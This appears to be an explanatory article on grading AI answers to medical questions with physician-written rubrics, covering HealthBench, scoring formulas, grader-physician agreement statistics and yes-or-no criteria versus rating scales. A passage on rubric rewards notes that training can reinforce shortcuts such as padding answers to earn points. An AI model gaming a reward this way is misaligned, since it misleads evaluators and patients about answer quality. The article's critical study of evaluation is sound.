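# Grading AI answers to medical questions with physician-written criteria, and AI models as the graders

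## How marking criteria turn an answer into a score

Rubric-based grading is a method for marking free-text answers to medical questions. For each question, physicians list what a good answer should and should not contain, and assign points to each item. A grader then decides which items apply to the answer. Researchers mostly use the method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the grader is now usually a language model too. AI companies report the scores when they present new models, and some developers train models to score higher.

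### Why free-text answers are hard to mark

A multiple-choice exam is easy to mark because each question has one right letter, and a short program can count how often a model picks it. But current models pick it nearly every time. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models 319 questions about clinical guidelines. The weakest model got 311 right and the strongest 318, so these questions no longer distinguish one model from another. On clinical scenarios that the models had to answer in their own words, the same ten earned between 18% and 66% of the available points. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of this drop comes from the change in format and marking, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone.

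Advice to a patient has no answer key. For example, a doctor wants to start a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes on insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. Two good doctors would tell her different things in a different order, and both answers could be fine. Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with a reference text, which is little help here because an answer can copy almost every word of the reference and still get the dose wrong.

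Physicians could mark every answer themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert marking as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria. At HealthBench's average of roughly ten criteria per conversation, a physician marking those 12,200 answers would face some 120,000 separate decisions, and the work would start again with the next model release. Researchers have therefore turned to AI graders. Li and colleagues found 7 healthcare studies that used them in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

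### Criteria, points and the grader

A rubric is the list of weighted criteria for marking one answer. Each criterion is a single statement that the answer either meets or does not. Criteria that describe something desirable carry positive points, and those that describe an error or a hazard carry negative points. In HealthBench and many of its descendants, the points run from −10 to +10. A model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is an AI model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

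The HealthBench prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reprint in full, gives the grader the conversation, the answer and one criterion. The grader returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false, and the process repeats for each remaining criterion. The grader doesn't add up points or form an overall impression of the answer.

Under that prompt, an answer must satisfy every requirement in a criterion, except where the criterion only lists examples. An answer that warns of cramps from iron tablets therefore meets a criterion about gut side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". For criteria with negative points, "true" means that the fault is present, so a concise answer gets "false" on the criterion "Is overly verbose", which is the good result. A grader that starts judging whether the answer is good, instead of whether the criterion is met, will reverse these verdicts.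 The prompt includes two worked examples and a closing restatement of this rule, presumably because graders do make this mistake.

### The formula

The score of one answer is a fraction:

score = (points of all criteria met, penalties included) ÷ (sum of all positive points available)

Penalties lower the numerator but don't change the denominator. An answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1, and one with enough penalties scores below 0. The benchmark software then averages the scores over all conversations and clips that average to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative average becomes 0.

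The example of the woman who fears needles comes from *HealthBench*, a documentation page in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of model tests. The page illustrates the calculation with six criteria, and its sample answer meets all four positive ones. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical second answer that is too technical and never refers her to a clinician about the dose.

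| Criterion | Points | Full answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is indicated | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about dosing | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains in overly complex technical terms | −2 | 0 | −2 |
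| Score | 22 available | 22/22 = 1.00 | 16/22 = 0.73 |

Under the same six criteria, an answer that meets all four positive criteria but invents a clinical fact scores 14/22, or 0.64, while one that invents nothing but omits the needles and the dosing advice scores 12/22, or 0.55. The first answer scores higher because points for meeting positive criteria can offset a penalty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with a different scoring rule, calls HealthBench's method "compensatory" for this reason. Zhao and colleagues chose a harsher rule, under which an item scores zero if the answer triggers any safety-critical error. This rule suits judging whether an answer is safe to send to a patient, but it also makes the item's score depend on a single verdict, so one grader mistake can reduce an otherwise good answer's score to zero.

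A rubric can also penalise one fault more than once. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company Synduct about its own medical assistant, gives an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. The assistant's answer mentions fluid resuscitation (+7) but gives no specific dose for the clotting factor (0 of 8). It also never says to call for emergency help, which loses the 10 points available for saying so and incurs a separate 10-point penalty. On the four criteria in the example, the answer therefore scores −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with the call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. That weight may be right for the advice the clinician most needed, but it was a choice made in writing the rubric, and it isn't visible in the final score.

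Different software handles the −0.12 differently. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores for single answers and clips only the average, raising it to zero if it is negative. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging, as does *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark built from online consultations. Averaged with one perfect answer, the haemophilia answer gives 0.44 under the first convention and 0.50 under the second. Clipping can also hide how poorly the lowest-ranked models did. On a hard subset of 119 conversations, Flathers and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with a confidence interval of zero width. They clip the average, so the unclipped average was almost certainly negative, but the table doesn't show by how much.

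Other papers change the formula. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of clinical notes, uses only positive weights, so an error can keep a note from earning points but can't subtract any. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives half credit for some partly met criteria and deducts half a criterion's points for some errors. One answer in that study fully met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71 out of 100. Yes-or-no marking that counted the partly met criteria as not met would have given it 14.29. Because formulas differ, scores of 60% on two medical benchmarks may be barely comparable.

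### Checking the grader

These numbers mean little if the grader's verdicts are wrong. Researchers therefore run a meta-evaluation, in which they have the grader mark answers that physicians have already marked and compare the verdicts. They commonly use three statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same grader.

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two graders give the same mark. It can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that 77% of 60,896 physician verdicts were "met". A grader that always answered "met" without reading anything would therefore agree with 77% of those verdicts.

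Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. The lazy grader always marks "met" and the physicians do so 77% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 77%. The lazy grader's actual agreement is also 77%, so subtracting chance agreement leaves 0, and kappa is 0. A grader that always matched the physicians would get a kappa of 1.

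Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the grader was right when it gave that verdict) and recall (the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that it found) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). On "met", the grader that always answers "met" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87. On "not met" its F1 is 0 because it never gives that verdict, so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

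A grader that does read might correctly pass 65 of the 77 met criteria and catch 12 of the 23 unmet ones. Its raw agreement would again be 77%, but its kappa would be 0.36 and its macro F1 0.68. Li and colleagues found raw agreement between model graders and experts of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83, and kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 across ten. One study reported both measures, with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

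Kappa can be misleadingly low when two graders mark nearly every criterion "met", even if they rarely disagree. If each passes 95 of 100 criteria and they agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16. To avoid this problem, Flathers and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead when they measured how well their clinicians agreed on which conversations concerned mental health.

These figures also need to be compared with how often physicians agree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians independently marked the same 911 items in a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. They agreed on 75.6% of the items, slightly below the lazy grader's figure on HealthBench. But their kappa was 0.51, which implies that they would have agreed on only about half of the items by chance.

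### Three questions that a score can hide

A claim that a model grader is reliable can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One question is whether the grader applies the criteria as a physician would. A meta-evaluation tests this, and its result depends heavily on the reference standard. Hisada and colleagues tested nine model graders, which reached macro F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851, all above the 0.756 between individual physicians. The models were compared with a standard in which a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements, while the physicians' figure compares one person's marks with another's before disagreements were settled, so these scores don't show that models mark better than doctors.

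Agreement among model graders is even weaker evidence, because the graders could all be making the same mistakes. Flathers and colleagues had models from three companies mark the same answers, and the three produced almost the same ranking of the 20 models. But they differed in strictness: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 0.077 above the common average, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.045 below it. That difference is about as large as the gap between the first and fifteenth models in the ranking, so scores from different graders shouldn't be put in the same table.

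A grader can also apply every criterion faithfully and still produce a bad score if the criteria do not capture what matters. In a chest-pain case reported by Hisada and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 advised a user in Japan to call 119 for an ambulance, the correct number there. The answer scored 0.51 under a machine translation of the original criteria, which were written for Brazil, partly because they required Brazilian emergency numbers. It scored 0.84 after Japanese physicians revised the criteria, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts changed. Of 54 answers from 18 models, with three attempts each, none met the translated emergency-call criterion and 48 met the revised one.

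Geography explained only some of the faults that the reviewers corrected. Over a third came from the original HealthBench rubrics, including a penalty of 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions and a rubric that both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medication. The overall ranking of models still stayed largely the same under both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.82, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the individual marks are sound.

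A score that works in a benchmark may be less reliable when it is used for training. In a benchmark, the rubric measures answers from a model that hasn't been trained to score well on it. Once the score becomes a rubric reward, the signal that training increases, training reinforces any easy way of earning points. The most obvious way is to write longer answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a positive criterion. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers, scores rose with length in both. For one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median answer grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900. Some of the added text was no doubt useful to a patient, but the higher scores don't show how much.

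The details of the formula also matter more when the score is used to train a model. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to hospital decision support, uses the same fraction but clips each answer's score to between 0 and 1. An answer at −0.12 and a far more dangerous one at −1 therefore both get a reward of 0, so training does not favor the milder failure.

In *Health-SCORE* (2026), after a model was trained on rubric rewards, its average answer length fell from 683 tokens (word fragments) to 364. The paper nonetheless warns that shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts to a higher score. It recommends testing such models on independent criteria written by humans and reading their answers for repetitive or templated behaviour.

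## Yes-or-no criteria compared with rating scales

The older way to mark a free-text answer is to rate it on a scale, known as a Likert scale. A rater might answer the question "How well does this answer use the patient's health data?" with a number from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). Two raters can notice the same fault and still choose different numbers, because one thinks a missing cholesterol value deserves a 3 and the other a 4. A developer also can't tell from the number what to fix. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes Likert scales as the most common scoring format, but one whose subjectivity makes results hard to reproduce.

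### Google's Precise Boolean rubrics

Metwally and McDuff (2025), in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, describe how their team at Google Research replaced such ratings with yes-or-no questions. The team worked on metabolic health, which covers diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. It started with questions that used rating scales or open-text replies, and rewrote them over several rounds until a rater could answer each one with yes or no. The team calls the result a "Precise Boolean" rubric, after the programming term for a true-or-false value. As a made-up example, the question about health data might become one question on whether the answer mentions the patient's fasting glucose, another on whether it says the value is high, and similar questions for each other measurement that matters.

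Replacing the original scale with yes-or-no questions produces a much longer list. A model grader can get through all of it, but the team found it too much work for human raters. Most of the questions are also irrelevant to any one answer. For example, someone who asks about sleep doesn't need a check on cholesterol. The team therefore added a filter, and calls the filtered version "Adaptive". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the user's question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the criterion is relevant. Compared with the majority vote of three medical experts on relevance, Gemini had an average accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 score of 0.83.

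Nearly a quarter of the filter's decisions were therefore wrong by the experts' standard. Metwally and McDuff found that raters agreed with each other about as well using Gemini's selection of criteria as using the experts', and that average scores followed a similar trend. They conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough. The agreement figure is weak support for this, because raters can still agree when the filter has dropped an important criterion, such as the only one about kidney function. The similar scores are better evidence, but the filter could drop a safety question for a few answers without changing the average much.

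Medical experts and non-experts both rated answers, as did an automated grader. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from raters and random error)

The ICC is near 1 when scores depend almost entirely on which answer is being marked, and near 0 when they depend mostly on the rater and on chance. It was significantly higher with yes-or-no questions than with Likert scales. The adaptive version kept that advantage and took about half as long as the Likert scales, with both experts and non-experts saving time. The automated grader's scores also tracked human scores more closely with yes-or-no questions, and Metwally and McDuff describe its marking as comparable to expert judgement.

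Some of the improvement may come from asking more questions. A score averaged over 30 verdicts is steadier than one based on a handful of ratings, because individual errors tend to cancel out. A much longer list of 1-to-5 ratings might also have raised the ICC, although it would have taken raters even more time.

### Consistency and sensitivity to faults

Raters can agree and still miss what is wrong with an answer, so the Google team also tested whether scores fell when answers got worse. In one test, it gave a model increasing amounts of a user's health data, assuming that more data would lead to better answers. Average yes-or-no scores rose with the amount of data, but Likert scores barely changed, especially when a model did the rating.

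A second test used real data from 141 people with confirmed metabolic conditions, such as diabetes or severe obesity. They came from a Google study of about 1,500 people that collected wearable device readings, blood tests and questionnaires. A model answered health questions about each person twice, first with all the data. The second time, the prompt left out the measurements most relevant to the person's condition and included an instruction not to use personal health data. An automated grader using yes-or-no questions consistently scored the first answer well above the second, but the gap was smaller and inconsistent when it used Likert scales.

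This test suits the yes-or-no method well. If many of the criteria require an answer to use the patient's data, an answer written under instructions to ignore the data will fail them. The test doesn't show whether the method would catch an answer that quotes every blood value correctly and then recommends the wrong drug. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later Google paper with several of the same researchers, makes a similar criticism, describing the earlier method as suitable for checking coverage of user data but not for open-ended health questions in general.

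Their replacement has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree that runs from broad skills, such as medical knowledge, down to single checks. A panel led by a physician built it after reviewing 4,000 questions from real users. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an automated grader that Google had already used at scale, which rates answers against general principles. Six other experts supplied the reference marks. The tree reached an ICC of 0.876 with these experts and a Cohen's kappa of 0.787, against 0.291 and 0.431 for the older grader. The kappas also varied a great deal with what the user had asked about:

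| Type of question | Kappa with yes-or-no criteria | Kappa with general principles |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Action plan | 0.806 | 0.364 |
| Symptoms | 0.724 | 0.540 |
| Explanation | 0.657 | 0.304 |

The yes-or-no criteria did better in every row, but it's unclear how much of their lead came from the format, because the tree also contains medical checks that the general principles leave out.

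### One model marking the same answers both ways

*LiveMedBench* offers a cleaner comparison because the same model used both methods. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, marked the answers to 50 randomly chosen cases criterion by criterion, with 292 criteria in all. It also rated the overall quality of each answer. Two physicians marked the same answers, and the mean of their scores was the reference.

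The criterion-based scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' mean, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The holistic ratings had a correlation of only 0.26, with a p-value of 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain it. The holistic ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to a bias towards long answers and insensitivity to safety hazards. It reports that criterion-based marking gave zero to answers with critical errors, such as a missed contraindication, that the holistic ratings did not penalise.

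However, the physicians also marked against the criteria, so their reference score leaves out anything the criteria leave out. A holistic rater who notices something else will look wrong even if the physicians would have agreed. In a fairer test, the physicians would also give holistic ratings, and both of GPT-4.1's scores would be compared with those. The sample is also small. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.31 to 0.71 for the criteria and from about −0.02 to 0.50 for the holistic ratings. The result favours criteria, but their true advantage could be much smaller than the difference between the two correlations.

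A correlation of 0.54 is not very high for a grader that had the same list of criteria as the physicians. On single verdicts, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.76 against the physicians, while the physicians reached 0.89 against each other. These F1 scores are comparable because the benchmark's team compared the model with each physician separately and averaged the two results. With only about six criteria per case, a few wrong verdicts can change a score considerably.

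### Expertise in the marking and in the writing

One explanation for why yes-or-no criteria work better than rating scales is that medical expertise goes into writing the criteria, so marking requires less of it. For example, a physician has to know that a patient on blood thinners should usually avoid ibuprofen, but once she has written the criterion "advises against ibuprofen", someone with no medical training can check whether an answer meets it.

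If this is right, non-physicians and models should mark precise criteria about as well as physicians do. Experts would still disagree, but mainly over what belongs on the list. Criteria that leave a judgement to the marker, such as "explains the risk appropriately", should remain difficult to mark, because the writer hasn't made the expert judgement in advance.

Google's results for non-expert raters fit the first of these expectations, and so does a check in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, PhysAssistBench, tests models that help a doctor by looking up hospital records and questioning a simulated patient. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, marks the answers. To check its marking, eight trained annotators, who were AI and language researchers and not physicians, marked the same 3,864 items on answers from one model, GLM-5, in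 English and Chinese. The annotators and GPT-5.4-mini agreed on 3,685 items, or 95.37%.

Du and colleagues report only raw agreement, but their other results allow a rough estimate of kappa. GLM-5 earned about 70% of the available marks across the whole benchmark. If the grader and the annotators each passed about 70% of the items in this sample, they would agree on 58% of items by chance, and kappa would be about 0.89.

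However, the grader saw the correct information from the patient's record alongside each criterion, so much of its work was comparing a given value with the one in the answer. No physician marked the items in this check either. The high agreement shows that a model and a careful layperson apply these criteria in the same way, but both could accept a clinical interpretation that a physician would reject.

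LiveMedBench counts against the strongest version of the idea, that writing the criteria takes all the expertise out of marking, because GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians less well than they agreed with each other. The reason could be missing medical knowledge or misreading, and the data can't separate the two because no human without medical training marked the same answers. Newer models may also have closed some of the gap. The criteria were an odd test of expert writing, since a small model extracted them from physicians' online replies and the two physicians rejected about 4% and 9% of them.

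Some evidence supports the expectation that judgement-heavy criteria stay difficult. In the check by Du and colleagues, agreement on factual accuracy was about 97% in English and 96% in Chinese, compared with about 94% and 91% on whether an answer made proper use of the earlier conversation. These differences are small but fit the expectation. The kappas from Zhang and colleagues also fit it, at 1.000 on questions about health data and 0.657 on requests for an explanation.

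### What happens when two experts write the criteria

The best evidence about writing rubrics comes from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, which graded clinical notes rather than answers to patients' questions. The notes came from Hyperscribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into updates to the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics, two working independently on each of 823 cases. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote weighted criteria that explained the choice.

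To test each rubric, the researchers had a model use it to score the best and worst notes three times each. They accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note exceeded the highest score for the worst one. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so nearly half didn't reliably reproduce the preferences of the people who wrote them. Some pairs of notes were almost equally good, which may explain some of the failures. One reviewer described the choice between them as "a distinction without meaningful difference". The clinicians also said that some of what they valued was hard to put into criteria, including how well a note recorded the patient's emotions.

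A model applied all the accepted rubrics and could give partial credit between 0 and 1 for each criterion, so the marking wasn't strictly yes-or-no. When the model marked the same note twice with the same clinician's rubric, the median difference was 0.00 percentage points. This means there was little random error, but the model could still have made the same mistake each time.

Agreement between rubrics was much lower. For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, the researchers ranked ten notes per case under both clinicians' rubrics and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of note pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.38 means that 69% of pairs were in the same order under both rubrics,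 compared with 50% expected by chance.

Since the same model applied both rubrics and hardly varied between runs, most of this disagreement must come from what the clinicians wrote, even though every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on avoiding repetition. The figures for the later versions are lower for a different reason. The median score had risen from about 84% to about 95% by then, and any two rankings are unlikely to agree closely when most of the notes are nearly equal in quality.

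These results fit the idea that yes-or-no criteria shift the need for expertise from grading to writing the criteria, but they also show a drawback. When two physicians rate the same answer differently, their disagreement is visible. If only one of them writes the rubric, every later grader applies that physician's view, and the scores can be very consistent even if a colleague would have written different criteria.

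The person who structures a rubric can also make medical choices without noticing. In Zhang and colleagues' tree, each branch divides its weight equally among the branches or criteria below it. If one of two main branches held two criteria and the other held ten, each criterion in the first would count for 25% of the total and each in the second for 5%. Splitting a topic into more criteria would therefore reduce the weight of each, even one about a dangerous drug interaction.

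### How much precision the writing needs

Careful criteria can take a lot of work. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics for 20 simulated consultations in a study of Google's AI co-clinician, a system that holds video consultations. Each item had to be visible in the recording, important enough that leaving it out could change the patient's care, and fair to doctors with different styles. The team tried the items out with a trained actor and rewrote the ambiguous ones. Raters still needed practice before the study began, so they marked the same consultations and settled their differences.

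Raters scored each item 0, 1 or 2 rather than yes or no, using a written description of what counted as absent, partly complete or fully adequate. This suggests that a scale with more than two scores can still be precise if its writer defines each one. Metwally and McDuff also accept that the finer gradations of a Likert scale are useful in some situations. With a yes-or-no criterion, someone has to decide whether a half-explained warning counts as present or missing.

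All this makes expert-written rubrics expensive. In the study of clinical notes, an accepted rubric took a clinician about 18 minutes and cost roughly $29.50, while OpenAI's o3 model wrote one for about $0.02. The model's rubrics did worse at first, as expected if a rubric's quality depends on its writer's expertise. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, rankings from the model's rubrics had a median tau of 0.34 to 0.44 with the clinicians' rankings, below the agreement between clinicians. For the last three versions, the median tau was 0.42 to 0.46, which equalled or exceeded the agreement between clinicians.

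This is real but limited evidence against the idea that only experts can write the criteria. Agreement among the clinicians had fallen by then, which made it an easier standard to match. The company that makes Hyperscribe also funded the study and employs several of its authors. The paper points out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different clinical matters. A model-written rubric could therefore reproduce a clinician's ranking and still omit the item she considers most important for the patient's safety.

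## HealthBench and the claim that a model marks as physicians do

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is probably the most widely used benchmark with physician-written criteria. Its grader is GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's paper argues that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Other researchers now rely on that claim. For example, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench criteria to mark Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The researchers left the marking to GPT-4.1 because their coders had no clinical training and there were 41,180 criteria to check.

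The claim holds for the criteria OpenAI tested. But these are few and unusually general, and some scores change a lot when a different model marks the answers.

### Conversations, themes and criteria

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's news report from the launch, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people probing models for weaknesses. The users include patients and clinicians, and OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

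Most HealthBench conversations are short. Liu and Liu (2025) found in *Dissecting HealthBench* that they average 107.5 words and that a quarter have 18 words or fewer. At least a third are a single brief message, although descriptions of the benchmark usually call the conversations "multi-turn". Agnoli and colleagues counted 1,714 one-message questions of 44 words or fewer among the conversations they used.

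Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, which Inspect Evals lists in its documentation:

| Theme | Conversations | What a good answer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fit the advice to local conditions and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handle ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Match what the user already knows |
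| Context seeking | 594 | Notice missing information and ask for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognise an emergency and direct the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Write or organise clinical documents |
| Response depth | 360 | Give the right amount of detail |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five "axes", or kinds of quality. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%.

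OpenAI also published two subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, on which o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, scored only 32%. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only the 34 consensus criteria, which are general criteria that several physicians agreed were important. Each of HealthBench's other criteria applies to a single conversation. For example, one awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

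### A separate request for each criterion

The benchmark software sends GPT-4.1 a new request for each criterion, so grading one answer can take 10 to 20 requests. Because each request starts afresh, a generous verdict on one criterion can't influence the next, but the grader also can't detect when two criteria contradict each other, as some in HealthBench do.

The verdicts are also somewhat random. OpenAI's software runs the grader at a temperature of 0.5, so the same request can produce different replies. Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, had their main grader, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, mark the same answers twice against unchanged criteria, and 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Their rubrics have about 13 criteria each, so roughly one verdict changed per answer. Such changes mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but they make the score of any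 single answer less certain.

### The comparison with physicians

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 individual judgements from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. In 94.1% of these combinations, exactly two physicians gave a judgement.

GPT-4.1 then marked the same cases and reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. When OpenAI compared physicians with each other, their macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 judgements and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians, a difference small enough to treat as a tie.

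OpenAI's paper also gives a range of 55% to 75% for agreement, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. The range looks like macro F1 scores for the separate themes, written as percentages. It doesn't fit raw agreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, which puts their raw agreement at about 78%. Even in the theme with the most disagreement, it was 70%.

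A macro F1 of 0.709 still leaves many errors. If GPT-4.1 marked criteria "met" 77% of the time, as the physicians did, it would match a physician on about 79% of verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.42. It would also mark "met" about 45% of the criteria that the physician had marked "not met". By the same arithmetic, a second physician would do so for about 48% of them. So GPT-4.1 does about as well as a second physician, but neither is a very reliable check on these criteria.

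The evidence therefore supports only the claim that replacing one physician with GPT-4.1 changes the verdicts about as often as replacing that physician with another. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1's verdicts are correct. When two physicians disagree, sometimes because the conversation leaves out information they need, there is no majority verdict to compare with GPT-4.1's.

### The criteria outside the comparison

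All 60,896 judgements concern the 34 consensus criteria, so the comparison does not directly test grading on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries met 91% of the consensus criteria on accuracy and completeness but only 43% of the question-specific ones. A grader that marks criteria as met too readily makes few mistakes when nearly all of them are met, but it would make many more on the question-specific criteria.

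An answer can also pass a general criterion despite containing a specific error. One consensus criterion requires an answer to be free of factually incorrect information, and GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the summaries on it. For many questions, physicians had also named a particular false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. GPT-4.1 found such a claim in 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check. Some of these claims may be unwise advice rather than false statements, so the two verdicts don't always conflict. But a high pass rate on the general criterion is weak evidence that the answers are safe.

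On the other hand, specific criteria could be easier to mark, because they leave less to the grader's judgement. The direct evidence is mixed. GPT-4.1 did worse than the physicians on LiveMedBench's case-specific criteria. The nine newer grader set-ups that Hisada and colleagues tested did better than individual physicians, although that comparison used a reviewed standard.

Hisada and colleagues also measured how far each grader's score for a consultation was from the score based on the physicians' reviewed marks. The average gap was 0.144 for Qwen3.8-27B, the best grader, and 0.261 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the worst. Between two individual physicians it was 0.235. An error of 0.144 matters little in an average over thousands of answers, but it is large for judging a single answer. Surprisingly, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked first and did better with its step-by-step reasoning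 turned off, so a newer or more capable model is not automatically a better grader.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a different test to check whether a grader responds to the wording of a criterion at all. Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrote criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations to mean the opposite, while the answers stayed the same. The paper assumes that a good grader would always reverse its verdict. As graders, Gemma, Google's family of open models, and Meta's LLaMA changed their verdicts between the original and rewritten criteria in only 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively.

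These figures probably make graders look worse than they are. If "advises rest" becomes "advises against rest", an answer that never mentions rest fails both versions, so the grader should give the same verdict twice. A 7-billion-parameter model may also have got some of the rewrites wrong, although the researchers checked some by hand. Still, these two problems probably don't explain all of the 83.2%. Testing a grader on a fixed set of criteria, such as the 34 consensus criteria, would not reveal that it marks mostly on how good the answer sounds.

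### Reruns with a different grader

Many teams don't use GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench. The version in Inspect Evals uses gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, unless the user chooses another. The maintainers reran several models from OpenAI's paper with this grader, and some of the scores came out very differently:

| Conversations marked | Model | Score in OpenAI's paper | Score with gpt-4o-mini as grader |
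|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| All 5,000 | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 250 from the full set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.387 |
| 250 from the full set | o1 | 0.42 | 0.398 |
| 250 from the full set | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| 250 from the full set | o3 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| 250 from Hard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.205 |
| 250 from Hard | o1 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
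| 250 from Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.243 |

The score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Hard changed most strikingly, rising from almost zero to 0.205. In OpenAI's paper, the model was far behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and some way behind o1. In the rerun, it was within 0.04 of Gemini and slightly ahead of o1, though by less than the margin of error.

The reruns on Hard changed the sample as well as the grader, using only 250 of the 1,000 conversations. The standard error for Claude was 0.017, so the difference of 0.185 is about eleven times what random sampling would typically produce. But the standard error assumes a random sample, and the maintainers' commands only cap the run at 250 conversations. If those 250 were easier than the rest, all three models would have scored higher.

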